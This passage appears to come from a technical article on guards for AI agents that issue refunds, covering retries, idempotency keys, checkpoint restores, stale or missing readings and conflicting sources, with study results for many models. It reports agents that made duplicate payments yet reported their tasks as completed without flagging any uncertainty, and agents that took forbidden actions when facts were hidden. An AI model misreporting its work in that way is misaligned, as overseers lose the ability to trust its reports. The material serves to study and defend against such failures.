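| 10:25:04 | Sends the request | It never reaches the processor | It waits in a queue | The processor pays 80 GBP |
| 10:25:14 | Timeout | Nothing paid | Nothing paid yet | 80 GBP paid |
| 10:25:16 | A read shows no refund | Nothing paid | Nothing paid yet | 80 GBP paid, but the copy is behind |
| 10:26:34 | Nothing new | Nothing paid | The processor pays 80 GBP | 80 GBP paid |
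| Total if the caller does nothing | | 0 GBP | 80 GBP | 80 GBP |
| Total if the caller sends an ordinary second request | | 80 GBP | 160 GBP | 160 GBP |

The caller sees the same thing in every history up to 10:25:16. Reading the authoritative records instead of a copy would reveal the payment whose reply was lost, but not the delayed request, because in that case the processor has not paid anything by 10:25:16.

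Liu and colleagues consider a retry justified if

$$\text{Protected}\ \vee\ \forall w\in W:\ \text{Ended}(w)\wedge\text{NoEffect}(w).$$

W is the set of histories that fit the evidence. A retry is protected if the service guarantees that repeating the request has no second effect. Without that guarantee, a retry is justified only if the first attempt ended without an effect in every history in W. A reading of "no refund" doesn't establish this, because W includes a history in which the first request is delayed and could take effect later. If the agent retries and the first request was lost, the customer gets the right amount, but the retry was still unjustified.

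### Idempotency keys

An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. A service can make refunds idempotent by accepting an idempotency key, an identifier that the client chooses for one operation and sends with every attempt. *Idempotent requests* describes how Stripe, a payment company, saves its response to the first request with a given key. If the key arrives again, Stripe returns the saved response without issuing a second refund. It also compares the parameters with those of the first request, so reusing a key with 800 GBP instead of 80 GBP produces an error.

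The service has to record the request's key and its effect together. In He and Yu's design, it writes both in one database transaction. A duplicate that arrives before the transaction finishes has to wait. If the transaction commits, the duplicate gets the stored receipt. If it fails, the database discards the key and the duplicate may run.

In *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security*, Retinraj (2026) examines a simulated service that checks each key on arrival but doesn't reserve it. The first request passes the check and is then delayed. A retry with the same key also passes, because nothing with that key has committed yet. The retry commits, and then the first request commits without being checked again. This is a TOCTOU error in the duplicate check. Retinraj found it by trying every sequence of up to four calls, which shows that the error can occur but doesn't measure how common it is.

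Keys also expire. According to Stripe's *Advanced error handling*, the older interface keeps them for at least 24 hours and the newer one for 30 days. In the older interface, reusing a key that Stripe has removed can start a new payment. A client that still doesn't know the outcome after 24 hours should therefore stop retrying, with the old key or a new one, and look up the payment. The older interface also saves server errors. If a refund goes through but Stripe returns error 500, every retry with that key gets the same error, so the client can't learn from retrying whether the refund went through.

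Even a perfect key identifies only a request, so if a colleague also refunds the order on the processor's website, with a different key or none, both refunds go through. The shop could derive the key from the order number so that two agents use the same one, but a legitimate second refund of the same amount would then return the first one's receipt instead of going through. A "not refunded" condition inside the write, like the one in the ShiftGuard tests, also detects the colleague's refund.

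*Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools* (Li, 2026) shows that retrying without a key can do harm even when an operation sets a value instead of adding to it. Suppose an agent sets the refund allowance to 100 GBP, gets a timeout and successfully retries. A manager lowers the allowance to 50 GBP, and then the delayed first attempt arrives and sets it back to 100. Li reproduced such errors in real tools by pausing the first attempt. In one test, a delayed command added a file back to a planned code change after a later command had removed it.

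The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets developers label a tool as idempotent, but this label only describes the tool and doesn't make it safe to retry. In one case, a file-writing tool with this label was called, the first attempt paused, and a retry reported success. The first attempt then resumed and cleared the file before rewriting it, which left the file temporarily empty.

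### Keys that the model writes again

Many agent frameworks save checkpoints so that an agent can resume after a crash. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that restoring a checkpoint resets the agent but not the outside world. LangGraph, for example, saves a checkpoint after each step of a workflow. If one step issues a payment and then fetches the receipt, an agent that crashes while fetching the receipt resumes from a state before the payment and runs the whole step again.

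The second payment would be harmless if it carried the same key as the first, but a model that writes the key itself will probably write a different one. In *ACRFence* (March 2026), Zheng, Yang and colleagues tested this with a simulated bank and Claude Code running Qwen3-32B. The agent invented a random reference number for each transfer, which the bank used to detect duplicates. The agent made a duplicate transfer in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one.

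The test was small and used one model, but a better model would face the same problem. The checkpoint dates from before the transfer, so the restored model's context doesn't contain the old number, and a new random number will almost certainly be different. The restored agent can also hold a single-use approval that it has already used. In both trials where the approval service checked only the signature, it accepted the approval again. It rejected every reuse when it kept a list of used approvals.

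The researchers also found reports of repeated or misdirected actions in 12 agent frameworks, none of which guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once. The reports include problems as different as duplicate charges and an undo function that reverted another agent's work, so their number gives little indication of how often agents pay twice.

A model can also pick the wrong key when the right one is in the prompt. Liu and colleagues gave three GPT-5.6 models the original key and, in some versions of the prompt, an invalid extra one. The Luna model reused the original in only 10 of 40 cases when the extra key was labeled "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when it was labeled "Alternative key string". The Sol and Terra models always chose correctly. Ordinary programs can make the same mistake. *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) describes a storage system, Bodega, whose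 client gives each retry a new identifier, so the server can run the same write twice.

The guard can avoid all of this by generating the key itself, storing it, and replacing any key the model supplies.

### Recording the attempt before sending it

The guard has to store the key before it sends the request, because a crash between sending and storing can leave a paid refund with no record. If the guard writes the record first, as in LeanGuard's journal, it can still crash before the refund is made, so the record shows only that the refund may have happened. After a restart, the guard must consider the same three possible histories as after a timeout, but it still has the original key.

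The record must be stored outside the state that a restore resets, or it disappears along with the agent's memory. The guard also has to recognise a repeated call when the model has reworded it. The operation and order number may be enough to identify a repeated refund, but a reworded email is harder to match. Zheng and colleagues propose that a language model compare each call made after a restore with the log, ignoring details such as request numbers but not the recipient or amount. They have not built this system, and the comparing model could make mistakes.

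If the processor doesn't support keys, storing one achieves nothing. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a local record can't supply a capability the service lacks.

### Checking before a retry

Without keys, the obvious approach is to check for the action's effect and resend only if it is missing. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tests a wrapper around an agent's tools that does this. After an unclear error, it waits, checks the outside state and retries at most once. It also sends a key with each attempt.

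The August 2026 study used a Gemini Flash-Lite model and two simulated tasks, activating a customer's account and recording an invoice. The researchers injected timeouts, delayed updates, partial writes and conflicts at three frequencies. They made 25 runs for each combination of task, frequency and method, 300 in total. The table shows the share of runs with duplicate effects.

| Fault level | Customer: plain retry | Customer: wrapper | Invoice: plain retry | Invoice: wrapper |
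|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| Medium | 44% | 16% | 52% | 16% |
| High | 72% | 20% | 76% | 20% |

Four of the six reductions are statistically significant. The comparison favours the wrapper, since the other agent was told to retry without checking and to leave out keys. In a separate test on the customer task, an agent that checked but never retried had duplicates in about 20% of runs, compared with 28% for the full wrapper and 42% for plain retries. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from checking.

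The wrapper's remaining duplicates could have several causes. The check can miss an effect that is not yet visible. In the published algorithm, the wrapper also returns "failure" after its last retry without reading the reply, so the agent may repeat an action that worked. The key is a hash, a short code calculated from the agent's identity, the type of action, the arguments and the time period. If the agent repeats the call in the next time period or rewords a message, the key changes and no longer protects against a duplicate.

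### The exactly-once study

Li's *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (September 2026), a larger study, examined whether preventing duplicates depends mainly on the model, the software around it or the service. Li built LIMBO, a sandbox with six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. Nine models from five providers completed 25,930 runs, in which the sandbox injected faults such as timeouts and misleading errors. Agents could check the services' records, wait, or ask a simulated operator who knew what had actually happened. A program counted every effect, including those the agent later undid.

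These are the shares of runs with duplicates for eight of the models. Li left GPT-4.1 out of the combined figures because it completed only 87% of its runs.

| What happened | Six stronger models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| The action succeeded but the reply was lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| The action succeeded but the service returned error 500 | 8% | 47% |
| The request was still in flight and committed after 90 seconds | 56% | about 70% |
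| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 75% |

In the first two rows, checking the records can show whether the action has already happened, and the stronger models usually checked. In the third row, the same check finds nothing, so the agent sends a second request. In the last row, the agent receives an ordinary success message and has no reason to check.

The agents' reports usually did not reveal the problem. Of the 1,279 runs with a duplicate in the main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed in 90%, and in 80% it also listed no action as uncertain.

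Li then compared recovery methods on four of the models. The table gives the share of runs with duplicates across eight kinds of fault.

| Recovery method | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | MAI-Code-1.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 23% | 26% | 40% |
| Advice in the prompt | 22% | 23% | 23% | 32% |
| Automatic retries, hidden from the model | 49% | 49% | 49% | 52% |
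| Check before a retry | 22% | 23% | 27% | 35% |
| Li's guard | 24% | 23% | 24% | 23% |
| Perfect read of the current state | 18% | 18% | 19% | 24% |
| Perfect read that includes requests in flight | 12% | 12% | 12% | 15% |

Li's guard checks whether the action has already happened before a retry, adds keys where the service accepts them, and blocks repeats whose outcome it can't verify. It helped the weakest model a lot but barely helped the others. With GPT-6 Sol, it increased the duplicate rate for delayed requests from 50% to 71%. The guard had notified the model that it would check before any identical retry, and the model then asked the operator less often. Automatic retries did the most damage because they sent the request again before the model received an error.

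The percentages depend on the faults Li chose, so they don't show how often real agents pay twice. Li also instructed the agents to perform every action exactly once. When Li removed that instruction, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a check could resolve.

### Why a perfect read still left duplicates

When requests took 90 seconds to commit, agents made duplicates in 46% of runs, even when the guard could read the true current state. The guard correctly found that the first request had not yet taken effect and allowed a retry, but the first request then committed as well.

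Li proves that no amount of checking can guarantee that a task is completed exactly once unless there is a limit on how long a request can be delayed. Suppose a guard always completes the task when the first request is lost. It must then resend the request within some time T. If the first request is instead delayed for longer than T, the guard has exactly the same evidence until it resends, so it resends in this case too, and both requests commit.

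If the service guarantees that every request commits within a time Δ or not at all, and its reads are at most λ behind, the guard can wait until

$$t_{\text{sent}}+\Delta+\lambda$$

and then check. For an email that leaves after 90 seconds and a "Sent" folder that is two minutes behind, this means waiting three and a half minutes. Agents in the study often waited only for the folder's delay, counted from the error. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute and then resent the request made a duplicate.

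When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, a guard that assumed a limit of two minutes reduced duplicates to 1%. In another test, the delays varied randomly between 40 seconds and two hours. A guard that assumed a limit of one hour still left duplicates in 16% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes.

Keys worked better. When Li changed the services so that every write accepted a key, agents used keys in 98% of runs, and the overall duplicate rate without a guard fell from 28% to 4%. With the random delays, duplicates fell to 8% and the average run took less than a minute. In tests with delayed requests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate, compared with 68% of the 56 retries whose first attempt had no key. In two cases the model changed the key, for example by adding "-retry1", and both caused duplicates.

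Giving agents a way to look up an action can make them more likely to duplicate it. Agents made duplicates in about 30% of runs when the service offered a lookup, compared with 13% when it didn't. Without a lookup, the stronger models usually asked the operator, who knew about the delayed request.

### What the service has to provide

On its own, a guard can record each attempt, keep one key per operation, turn off automatic retries and stop its own agents from repeating an action whose outcome is unknown. If the reply to a completed refund was lost and the service offers an up-to-date read, the guard can also find the refund and skip the retry. To complete a refund safely when the first request may still be in flight, the guard needs at least one of the following from the payment processor.

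| What the processor offers | What the guard can do after a timeout |
|---|---|
| Keys that it reserves on arrival | Resend with the same key until the key expires |
| A status lookup that also shows pending requests | Wait for a final status, then resend only if the request failed |
| A firm limit on how late a request can commit | Wait for that time plus the read delay, then check |
| A "not refunded" condition that it tests at the commit | Resend, since only one of the two refunds can commit |

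The status lookup has to be accurate. In Retinraj's tests, a guard resent a request only after the service reported it as absent. This produced no duplicates as long as the service reported pending requests correctly, but duplicates became possible again when it reported a pending request as absent.

If the processor offers none of these, the guard can hold back the second request and pass the case to a person. The customer may then wait for a refund that was never sent. The customer could also still be refunded twice, because the network can deliver a single request twice and only the processor can detect the duplicate.

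## What a guard can conclude from old, missing or contradictory readings

After a timeout, an unprotected retry is justified only if the first attempt failed in every history that fits the evidence. A guard can evaluate any predicate in a similar way, by checking whether it holds in all, some or none of the world states compatible with the guard's readings.

### One rule for all three problems

Let C be the set of states compatible with the readings, and let P(s) mean that the predicate holds in state s. The verdict is

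$$V(P)=\begin{cases}\text{true} & \text{if } P(s) \text{ for every } s\in C\\ \text{false} & \text{if } P(s) \text{ for no } s\in C\\ \text{unknown} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose every condition for the 80 GBP refund holds, except that the payment processor's reply omits whether it has already refunded the order. Two states fit the readings, one with an earlier refund and one without, so the verdict is unknown. But if the allowance had only 50 GBP left, the predicate would be false in both states, and the guard could block the refund without finding out whether there was an earlier one.

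The idea comes from database research. Imieliński and Lipski (1984) studied how to get partial but correct answers from tables in which some entries are null, meaning "value at present unknown". Such a table represents a set of possible worlds, which differ in the values that fill the gaps. As *A Formalization of SQL with Nulls* (2020) explains, researchers look for "certain" answers, which are true in all of those worlds. *Consistent query answers in inconsistent databases* (Arenas, Bertossi and Chomicki, 1999) extended the approach to databases whose records contradict each other. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI agents, whose observations can show that a claim is true, show that it is false, or leave it open.

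A guard seldom has to list the states one by one. If the allowance is somewhere between 85 and 100 GBP, testing the lowest figure is enough to show that 80 GBP fits. Deciding which states belong in C is harder. If the guard leaves out the actual state, it can reach a definite but wrong verdict. If it includes every far-fetched possibility, such as the processor having lost its records, nearly every verdict is unknown.

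Akewar and Ranjan (2026), in *SafeCommit*, draw this line statistically. Their system scores each candidate state by the age and source of the records behind it and by how well it fits the other evidence. It keeps the states that pass a threshold, which past cases have shown to retain the real state at least 95% of the time. An action may run only if it is safe in every remaining state, so at most 5% of decisions should end in an unsafe action. If the original list of candidates lacks the real state with probability β, the limit rises to

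$$\beta + (1-\beta)\times 0.05,$$

which is 14.5% for β = 0.1.

Akewar and Ranjan tested the method in a simulator with outdated, conflicting and forged records and with permissions that had changed.

| Method | Unsafe actions | Tasks completed | No action taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the most plausible state | 41.2% | 58.8% | 0% |
| Act only if safe in every remaining state | 2.5% | 44.7% | 52.8% |
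| The same, with up to two extra lookups | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0% |

The strict rule prevented most unsafe actions, but without further lookups it left more than half of the tasks undone. In this test, the list of candidate states always included the actual state, which a real system can't guarantee.

### How long an old reading stays useful

An old reading is compatible with every state that could have developed since, so its value depends on how the fact can change.

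Some facts stay true once they become true. Once the processor has issued a refund for an order, it will always be true that it issued one, even if the bank later returns the money. A day-old reading that shows a refund is therefore still enough to block another. A reading that shows no refund can be wrong a second later, so the guard can rely on it only briefly to allow one.

Other facts change at a limited rate. Suppose the allowance was 100 GBP five minutes ago, nobody has topped it up, and everyone else together can spend at most 3 GBP a minute. They have spent between 0 and 15 GBP, so between 85 and 100 GBP is left. A refund of 80 GBP surely fits, one of 90 GBP may or may not fit, and one of 110 GBP surely doesn't. In general, if a reading of A₀ has age a and others can spend at most r per minute, a refund of x surely fits as long as

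$$x \le A_0 - ra, \qquad\text{or}\qquad a \le \frac{A_0-x}{r}.$$

For the 80 GBP refund, this gives 20/3 minutes, or 6 minutes and 40 seconds. The reading keeps aging until the refund commits, so if the refund then waits in a queue for two minutes, the reading is seven minutes old and guarantees only 79 GBP.

The system must enforce the limit. An average of 3 GBP a minute is not enough, because another agent could issue a single 80 GBP refund at any moment. A reservation gives the strongest limit, since nobody else can spend the reserved money.

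Facts such as the agent's authority can change completely at any time, so they need a fresh check. After the manager's 25-minute delay, the old readings in the refund example support these conclusions:

| Reading from 25 minutes ago | Conclusion now |
|---|---|
| The processor has issued a refund | Still true, so the guard can block |
| The processor has issued no refund | Unknown |
| 100 GBP left, with others limited to 3 GBP a minute | At least 25 GBP left, so 20 GBP fits and 80 GBP is unknown |
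| The agent has authority | Unknown |

Delivery is a borderline case of a permanent fact. A delivered parcel stays delivered, but a courier can correct a mistaken scan. A guard that treats a "delivered" reading as permanent is therefore assuming that such corrections are rare.

### Missing values and three-valued logic

The logician Stephen Kleene's three-valued logic is a simple way to calculate with missing facts. If false is 0, unknown is ½ and true is 1, then

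$$p\wedge q=\min(p,q),\qquad p\vee q=\max(p,q),\qquad \neg p=1-p.$$

If four of the refund's conditions are true and one is unknown, the minimum is ½ and the predicate is unknown. If any condition is false, the minimum is 0 and the predicate is false, whatever the missing fact turns out to be.

Kleene's logic is sometimes more cautious than the rule about all compatible states. Suppose a shop refunds defective items, and refunds non-defective items if they are returned within 14 days. A customer returns an item after five days, and the defect report is missing. The customer qualifies whether or not the item is defective, so the verdict should be true. Kleene's logic returns unknown because it evaluates "defective" and "not defective" separately, without using the fact that exactly one of them must be true.

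SQL uses this logic, and *No More Nulls!* (2023) gives a simpler example of the same problem. A query for all rows where x = x drops every row in which x is null, although any value equals itself. SQL's `WHERE` clause keeps a row only if the condition is true, so it drops rows where the condition is unknown as well as those where it is false. As a result, a conditional write usually fails safely. If the `refunded` field is null, `NOT refunded` is unknown, so the update changes no rows and no refund goes out.

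A different query can turn the same kind of gap into permission:

```sql
SELECT 'allow'
WHERE NOT EXISTS (
  SELECT 1 FROM refunds
  WHERE order_id = 12345 AND status = 'paid'
);
```

Suppose a refund for this order is in the table, but its status is null because the confirmation hasn't arrived. Comparing that null with "paid" gives unknown, so the inner query drops the row and returns nothing. `NOT EXISTS` is then true, and the guard allows a second refund. The error is that the inner query treats unknown as false before `NOT EXISTS` negates the result.

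Database constraints can also let missing values through. According to *Semantically Correct Query Answers in the Presence of Null Values*, SQL defines satisfaction differently for each type of constraint. A constraint such as `CHECK (remaining >= 0)` rejects a row only if the condition is false, so a row where `remaining` is null passes.

Guards outside databases have the same problem. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for military planning agents that checks, among other things, that medical records stay within approved computer systems. If an object has no location, the monitor treats every condition on its location as false, so a record that doesn't exist yet is never "outside its release domain". This makes sense for such a record, but if the location were missing because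 a lookup had failed, the monitor could miss a record in the wrong place.

*PRIME* (2026), a system that checks whether an agent's conclusions have enough evidence, takes the safer approach of treating a check it can't evaluate as establishing nothing. LeanGuard requires every relevant rule to evaluate without error, which serves the same purpose.

### When an empty result counts as a no

A payment processor doesn't store a record for each refund that hasn't happened. The guard has to infer "not refunded" from the absence of a record, and that works only if the records are complete. Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026), in *ClosureBench*, compare three ways to interpret an absent fact:

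- Under the open-world assumption, it is unknown.
- Under the closed-world assumption, it is false.
- Under the local closed-world assumption, it is false only for the kinds of facts that someone has declared complete, and unknown for the rest.

In one example, a service may go into production if it has passed its tests and has approval. The record shows that it passed the tests but doesn't mention approval. This means the service has no approval only if the list of approvals is complete. Otherwise, it may have an approval that wasn't recorded.

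A refund guard does best to treat a missing record as evidence of no refund only for the kinds of refund its list fully covers. The payment processor's list may include every card refund but no bank transfers or store credit. If it shows no refund for a customer, the guard can conclude that the customer has had no card refund, but not that they have had no refund at all. Even for card refunds, the guard needs every page of the list and a current reading.

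If the guard wrongly treats an incomplete list of approvals as complete, it may block a service that has approval. The same mistake with a list of refunds can let the agent refund a customer twice. A closed-world assumption is therefore cautious when the predicate requires a record to exist, and risky when it requires a record not to exist.

Belardinelli and colleagues tested whether language models follow such assumptions. They wrote 320 scenarios and posed each under all three assumptions, for 960 questions. The prompt named the assumption and listed the complete predicates, so the models didn't have to work them out. The middle column below covers the 192 scenarios in which the right answer depends on the assumption, and counts a scenario as correct only if the model got all three versions right. The last two columns come from follow-up tests in which the models chose an action or compared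 two sources.

| Model | Questions correct | Correct under all three assumptions | Asked for information when it should have denied | Treated a gap in an incomplete source as proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2% | 18.2% | 45.6% | 2.7% |
| Mistral Small | 80.4% | 27.6% | 39.0% | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.3% | 68.8% | 21.1% | 29.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.6% | 77.4% | 21.8% | 0% |
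| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.6% | 78.5% | 23.4% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9% | 99.3% | 0% | 0% |

The overall scores are misleading, because a program that always applies the same assumption gets 70% of the questions right but none of the 192 scenarios fully right. Most models were too cautious and answered "unknown" even when the prompt declared the source complete. DeepSeek V4 Flash was the main exception. In nearly 30% of the relevant cases, it made the error that would cause double refunds, treating absence from an incomplete source as proof.

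The questions were short and followed templates, and the models used no tools. Llama 4 Maverick's near-perfect score suggests that the questions were clear. A guard written in code can avoid the problem because a developer declares each source complete or incomplete once, and the program applies that setting every time. The declaration can still be wrong, for example after the shop starts issuing store credit.

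### Recording why a value is missing

A null doesn't show why the value is absent. *Query-driven Data Completeness Management* (2014), a thesis on incomplete databases, distinguishes three meanings of null, including a value that exists but is unknown and a value that doesn't apply. An empty refund date could mean that nobody has refunded the order or that somebody has but the date is missing.

Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, proposes that a guard attach a status to every piece of required evidence. For a search for refunds on order 12345, the statuses would work like this:

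| Status | Result of the search | "Not refunded" |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The processor lists a refund of 80 GBP | False |
| Empty match | The search works and finds nothing | True if the list is complete and current, otherwise unknown |
| Lookup error | The search times out | Unknown |
| Stale | The result is older than the policy allows | False if it showed a refund, otherwise unknown |

The last column applies the rules above, which are more precise than Song's, where any stale item counts as unresolved. Song forbids programs from turning an empty match or a lookup error into a default such as zero or false. Whether an empty match counts as a real "no" is a separate decision for each source. A refund guard needs that decision because the lookup for an honest customer normally returns an empty match. Song illustrates the method with examples but doesn't measure how many errors it prevents.

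A language model that prepares the evidence needs to be able to report a gap. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) instructs a model to mark a field "unknown" if the event doesn't determine its value, but notes that the model can still make mistakes.

### Facts that never reach the agent

Some partial readings contain no null or error. In *EpiSEM-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the tools leave out selected facts, but everything they return is true. In one of the benchmark's 300 pairs of tasks, an agent is asked to pay $42,800. The approver's limit is $30,000 in one version and $50,000 in the other, so the payment is allowed only in the second. When the limit is hidden, the agent can't tell the two versions apart from what it reads.

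GPT-6 Luna carried out the forbidden action in 3.0% of the tasks when all the facts were available. When the tools left out relevant facts, the rate rose to 21.0%, counting a task if any of the tested omissions led to the action. Averaged over the omissions, Luna's rate was 7.9%. Counting tasks the same way as for the 21.0% figure, the rate rose from 4.0% to 45.7% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and from 77.3% to 97.3% for Qwen3-14B. A guard that needs the limit to evaluate its predicate would return "unknown" in both versions.

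A guard can't detect every omission this way, because a search may leave out a record that nobody expected. Zhao and colleagues, for example, asked agents to cancel a flight for "Sophia Silva" when two reservations matched that name. They varied what the search returned and counted how often the agents went ahead. The newest models they tested were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

| What the search returned | 36 earlier models | Newest models |
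|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two matches, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two, with a note that there may be more | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

The newest models stopped whenever the search showed two records, but even they went ahead when nothing indicated a second one. Zhao and colleagues prove that if every lookup returns the same results whether one record matches or two, any agent is as likely to act without first asking the user when there are two as when there is one. An agent can avoid acting wrongly when two records match by asking every time, but then it also asks when only one matches. The same limit applies to a guard, so to check a predicate such as "exactly one customer matches", it needs a search that returns every match or at least the total number.

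A modified version of a retail test added a second customer with the same name and postcode. When the lookup returned the added customer first, the earlier models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. When the lookup also checked the customer's street, task completion stayed close to its level in the original test.

### Two sources that disagree

Suppose the order database marks an order as not refunded, but the payment processor lists a refund of 80 GBP. No state fits both readings, so C is empty. The formula then gives contradictory results, because any predicate holds in every state of an empty set and also in none. The guard has to discard at least one reading before applying the formula.

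Arenas and colleagues find which answers still hold in a contradictory database by using repairs, which are versions of the database that obey its rules and differ from the original as little as possible. An answer is consistent if it is true in every repair. Their example in *Answer Sets for Consistent Query Answering in Inconsistent Databases* is a table that lists V. Smith with salaries of both 5,000 and 8,000, although each person may have only one. One repair keeps 5,000 and the other keeps 8,000. Neither figure is certain, but Smith earns more than 4,000 in both repairs.

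If one source lists the remaining refund allowance as 90 GBP and another lists it as 120 GBP, a guard can conclude that an 80 GBP refund is within the allowance, assuming one of the sources is right. If both are out of date and only 40 GBP is left, the guard will wrongly allow the refund.

For the refunded order, the two repairs give opposite answers, so the verdict is unknown. A definite verdict requires a reason to prefer one source. The talk *Consistent Answers to Quantifier-Free Queries* suggests timestamps and source rankings as topics for future work.

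Choosing the value with the newest timestamp can fail because the timestamp may show when a program copied the value, not when the value was correct. Suppose the processor issues the refund at 10:10. At 10:20, a scheduled job updates the order database from a copy that is 15 minutes behind and writes "not refunded" with a time of 10:20. The guard then chooses this outdated value because its timestamp is newer, and allows a second refund.

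A majority vote fails if the sources aren't independent. The shop's help-desk software and sales reports may both copy their refund status from the order database. If the database shows no refund and a fourth source shows one, the vote is three to one against a refund. *NAQD Env* (2026), a test of whether agents withdraw plans when the reasons for them change, has a rule that a copy "falls with its origin". Under that rule, the three matching sources count as one, and the vote is a tie.

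Returning unknown avoids an arbitrary choice, but it can leave a customer waiting for money the shop owes. It also helps only when the guard has two readings that disagree. In the *SafeCommit* simulation, a method that held back when the evidence for different states was closely balanced completed only 48.1% of tasks and still acted unsafely in 19.2% of cases, often because the wrong record was more convincing.

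A guard can interpret contradictory readings better if it knows how each source tends to err. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026) tests assistants on sources that err in a particular direction, and some of its methods learn each source's bias from examples with known answers. The order database's flag has such a bias if it is set only by copying refunds from the processor. A delay can then leave the flag at "no" after a refund, but can't set it to "yes" before one. So if either source reads "yes", the guard can conclude that the order was refunded. This reasoning fails if another program can set the flag, such as one that sets it to "yes" and crashes before sending the money.

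A guard should usually trust the system that keeps the authoritative record, which here is the processor. But a query to the processor can return a wrong answer even if the processor's records are correct.

### Wrong answers that look normal

In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent slightly faulty queries to 15 public research databases. Eleven returned a wrong or incomplete result with a normal success code for at least one query. Ten ignored a misspelled or misnamed filter and counted everything, which made one count 691 times too large. Of the 14 databases where they could test page sizes, six returned fewer records than requested without reporting an error.

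Their system, SilentGuard, checks the answers by sending extra queries to the same service. Suppose a shop allows each customer three refunds, and the guard counts how many of a customer's orders are refunded. For a condition C added to a filter F, the counts must satisfy

$$N(F\wedge C)+N(F\wedge\neg C)=N(F).$$

Suppose a customer has six orders, two of them refunded. A working service returns 2 for refunded orders, 4 for the others and 6 for all orders, so the first two counts add up to the third. If the service ignores the refund filter, it returns 6 for each query, and the first two counts add up to 12 instead of 6. SilentGuard accepts only answers that pass this check. If the check fails, it repeats the original query once, and if the check fails again, it withholds the number from the agent.

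The equation assumes that no values are missing. If one order's refund status is null, SQL leaves that order out of both the refunded and the not-refunded counts. The sum is then 2 + 3, one less than the number of orders, and the check raises a false alarm.

Dip and colleagues tested seven open models on counting tasks with faults that persisted when the agent asked again.

| Treatment of a failed check | Wrong answers | Correct answers | Correct when there was no fault |
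|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 16.4% | 84.9% |
| Warn the agent | 70.1% | – | 86.3% |
| Warn it and allow "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 5.0% | 83.5% |
| Withhold the number | 1.7% | 2.4% | 84.9% |

The warning alone made little difference. With an earlier version of the check, the agents' stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43 after a warning, but they still reported the suspect number in 64.4% of those runs. Allowing the agents to give no number helped a lot on average, but the share of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% across models, compared with at most 4% with enforcement.

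Stronger models had the same problem. Without a check, GPT-5.6 Sol reported wrong counts in 89.4% of runs with faults. A warning reduced this to 11.3%, and SilentGuard reduced it to zero. The warning didn't help GPT-5.6 Luna at all.

SilentGuard achieves this by not answering most of the affected questions. Under faults, correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, and 95.8% of runs ended without a number. Some of the lost answers had been right by luck, and in others the fault broke the extra queries but not the original one. When a run ends without a number, the reading gives a guard no information about the state, and the verdict depends on whatever other evidence the guard has.

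The 1.7% also applies only to faults that the equation can detect. Dip and colleagues later wrote six new kinds of fault and tested the program without a model. Wrong answers fell from 61.1% to 24.5%, and correct ones from 38.9% to 19.0%. All the remaining wrong answers came from faults that left the equation true. For example, a service that matches the beginnings of words instead of whole words can return counts that are wrong but add up.

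Sending every query twice and using the second answer could not replace the check, because the service repeated its mistake and 74.4% of the answers were wrong. An automatic repair, which recalculated the count another way, did better on the faults it was designed for. On the six new faults, the repair returned 79 correct counts and 102 wrong ones, while SilentGuard returned 41 correct and 53 wrong. The repair had marked 49 of its wrong counts as verified.

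## Choosing between allowing, blocking, rereading and asking

When the verdict is unknown, the guard can allow the call, block it, try to get more information, or change the action.

| Option | What it needs from the surrounding systems |
|---|---|
| Allow | A way to detect and repair an unsafe write afterwards |
| Block | A notice that keeps the agent from retrying or finding a way around the guard |
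| Read again | A source that offers a stronger read than the last one |
| Wait | A known limit on how long the uncertainty can last |
| Reserve | A system that can set the money or right aside in one atomic step |
| Substitute | A smaller or reversible version of the action that passes its own check |
| Ask a person | Someone who has better evidence and is available in time |

The right substitute action depends on which fact is unknown. If the remaining allowance is unknown, the guard can pay part of the refund now and the rest later. That doesn't help when it is unclear whether the order has already been refunded, because even a small payment could be a duplicate. For deletions, moving the files to a folder that keeps them for 30 days works in most cases.

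Asking a person helps only if they can see something the guard can't. A manager looking at the same outdated order page will make the same mistake. The facts can also change while the manager decides. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes a checkpoint that blocks a call when the request is unclear, a fact is unverified or authority is missing. The checkpoint then asks the user, runs a limited check or hands the case to a person. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), the guard first sends the agent corrective feedback. If the agent uses up its retries, the guard permanently blocks the call, alerts a person and gives them the full history.

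### The cost of each error

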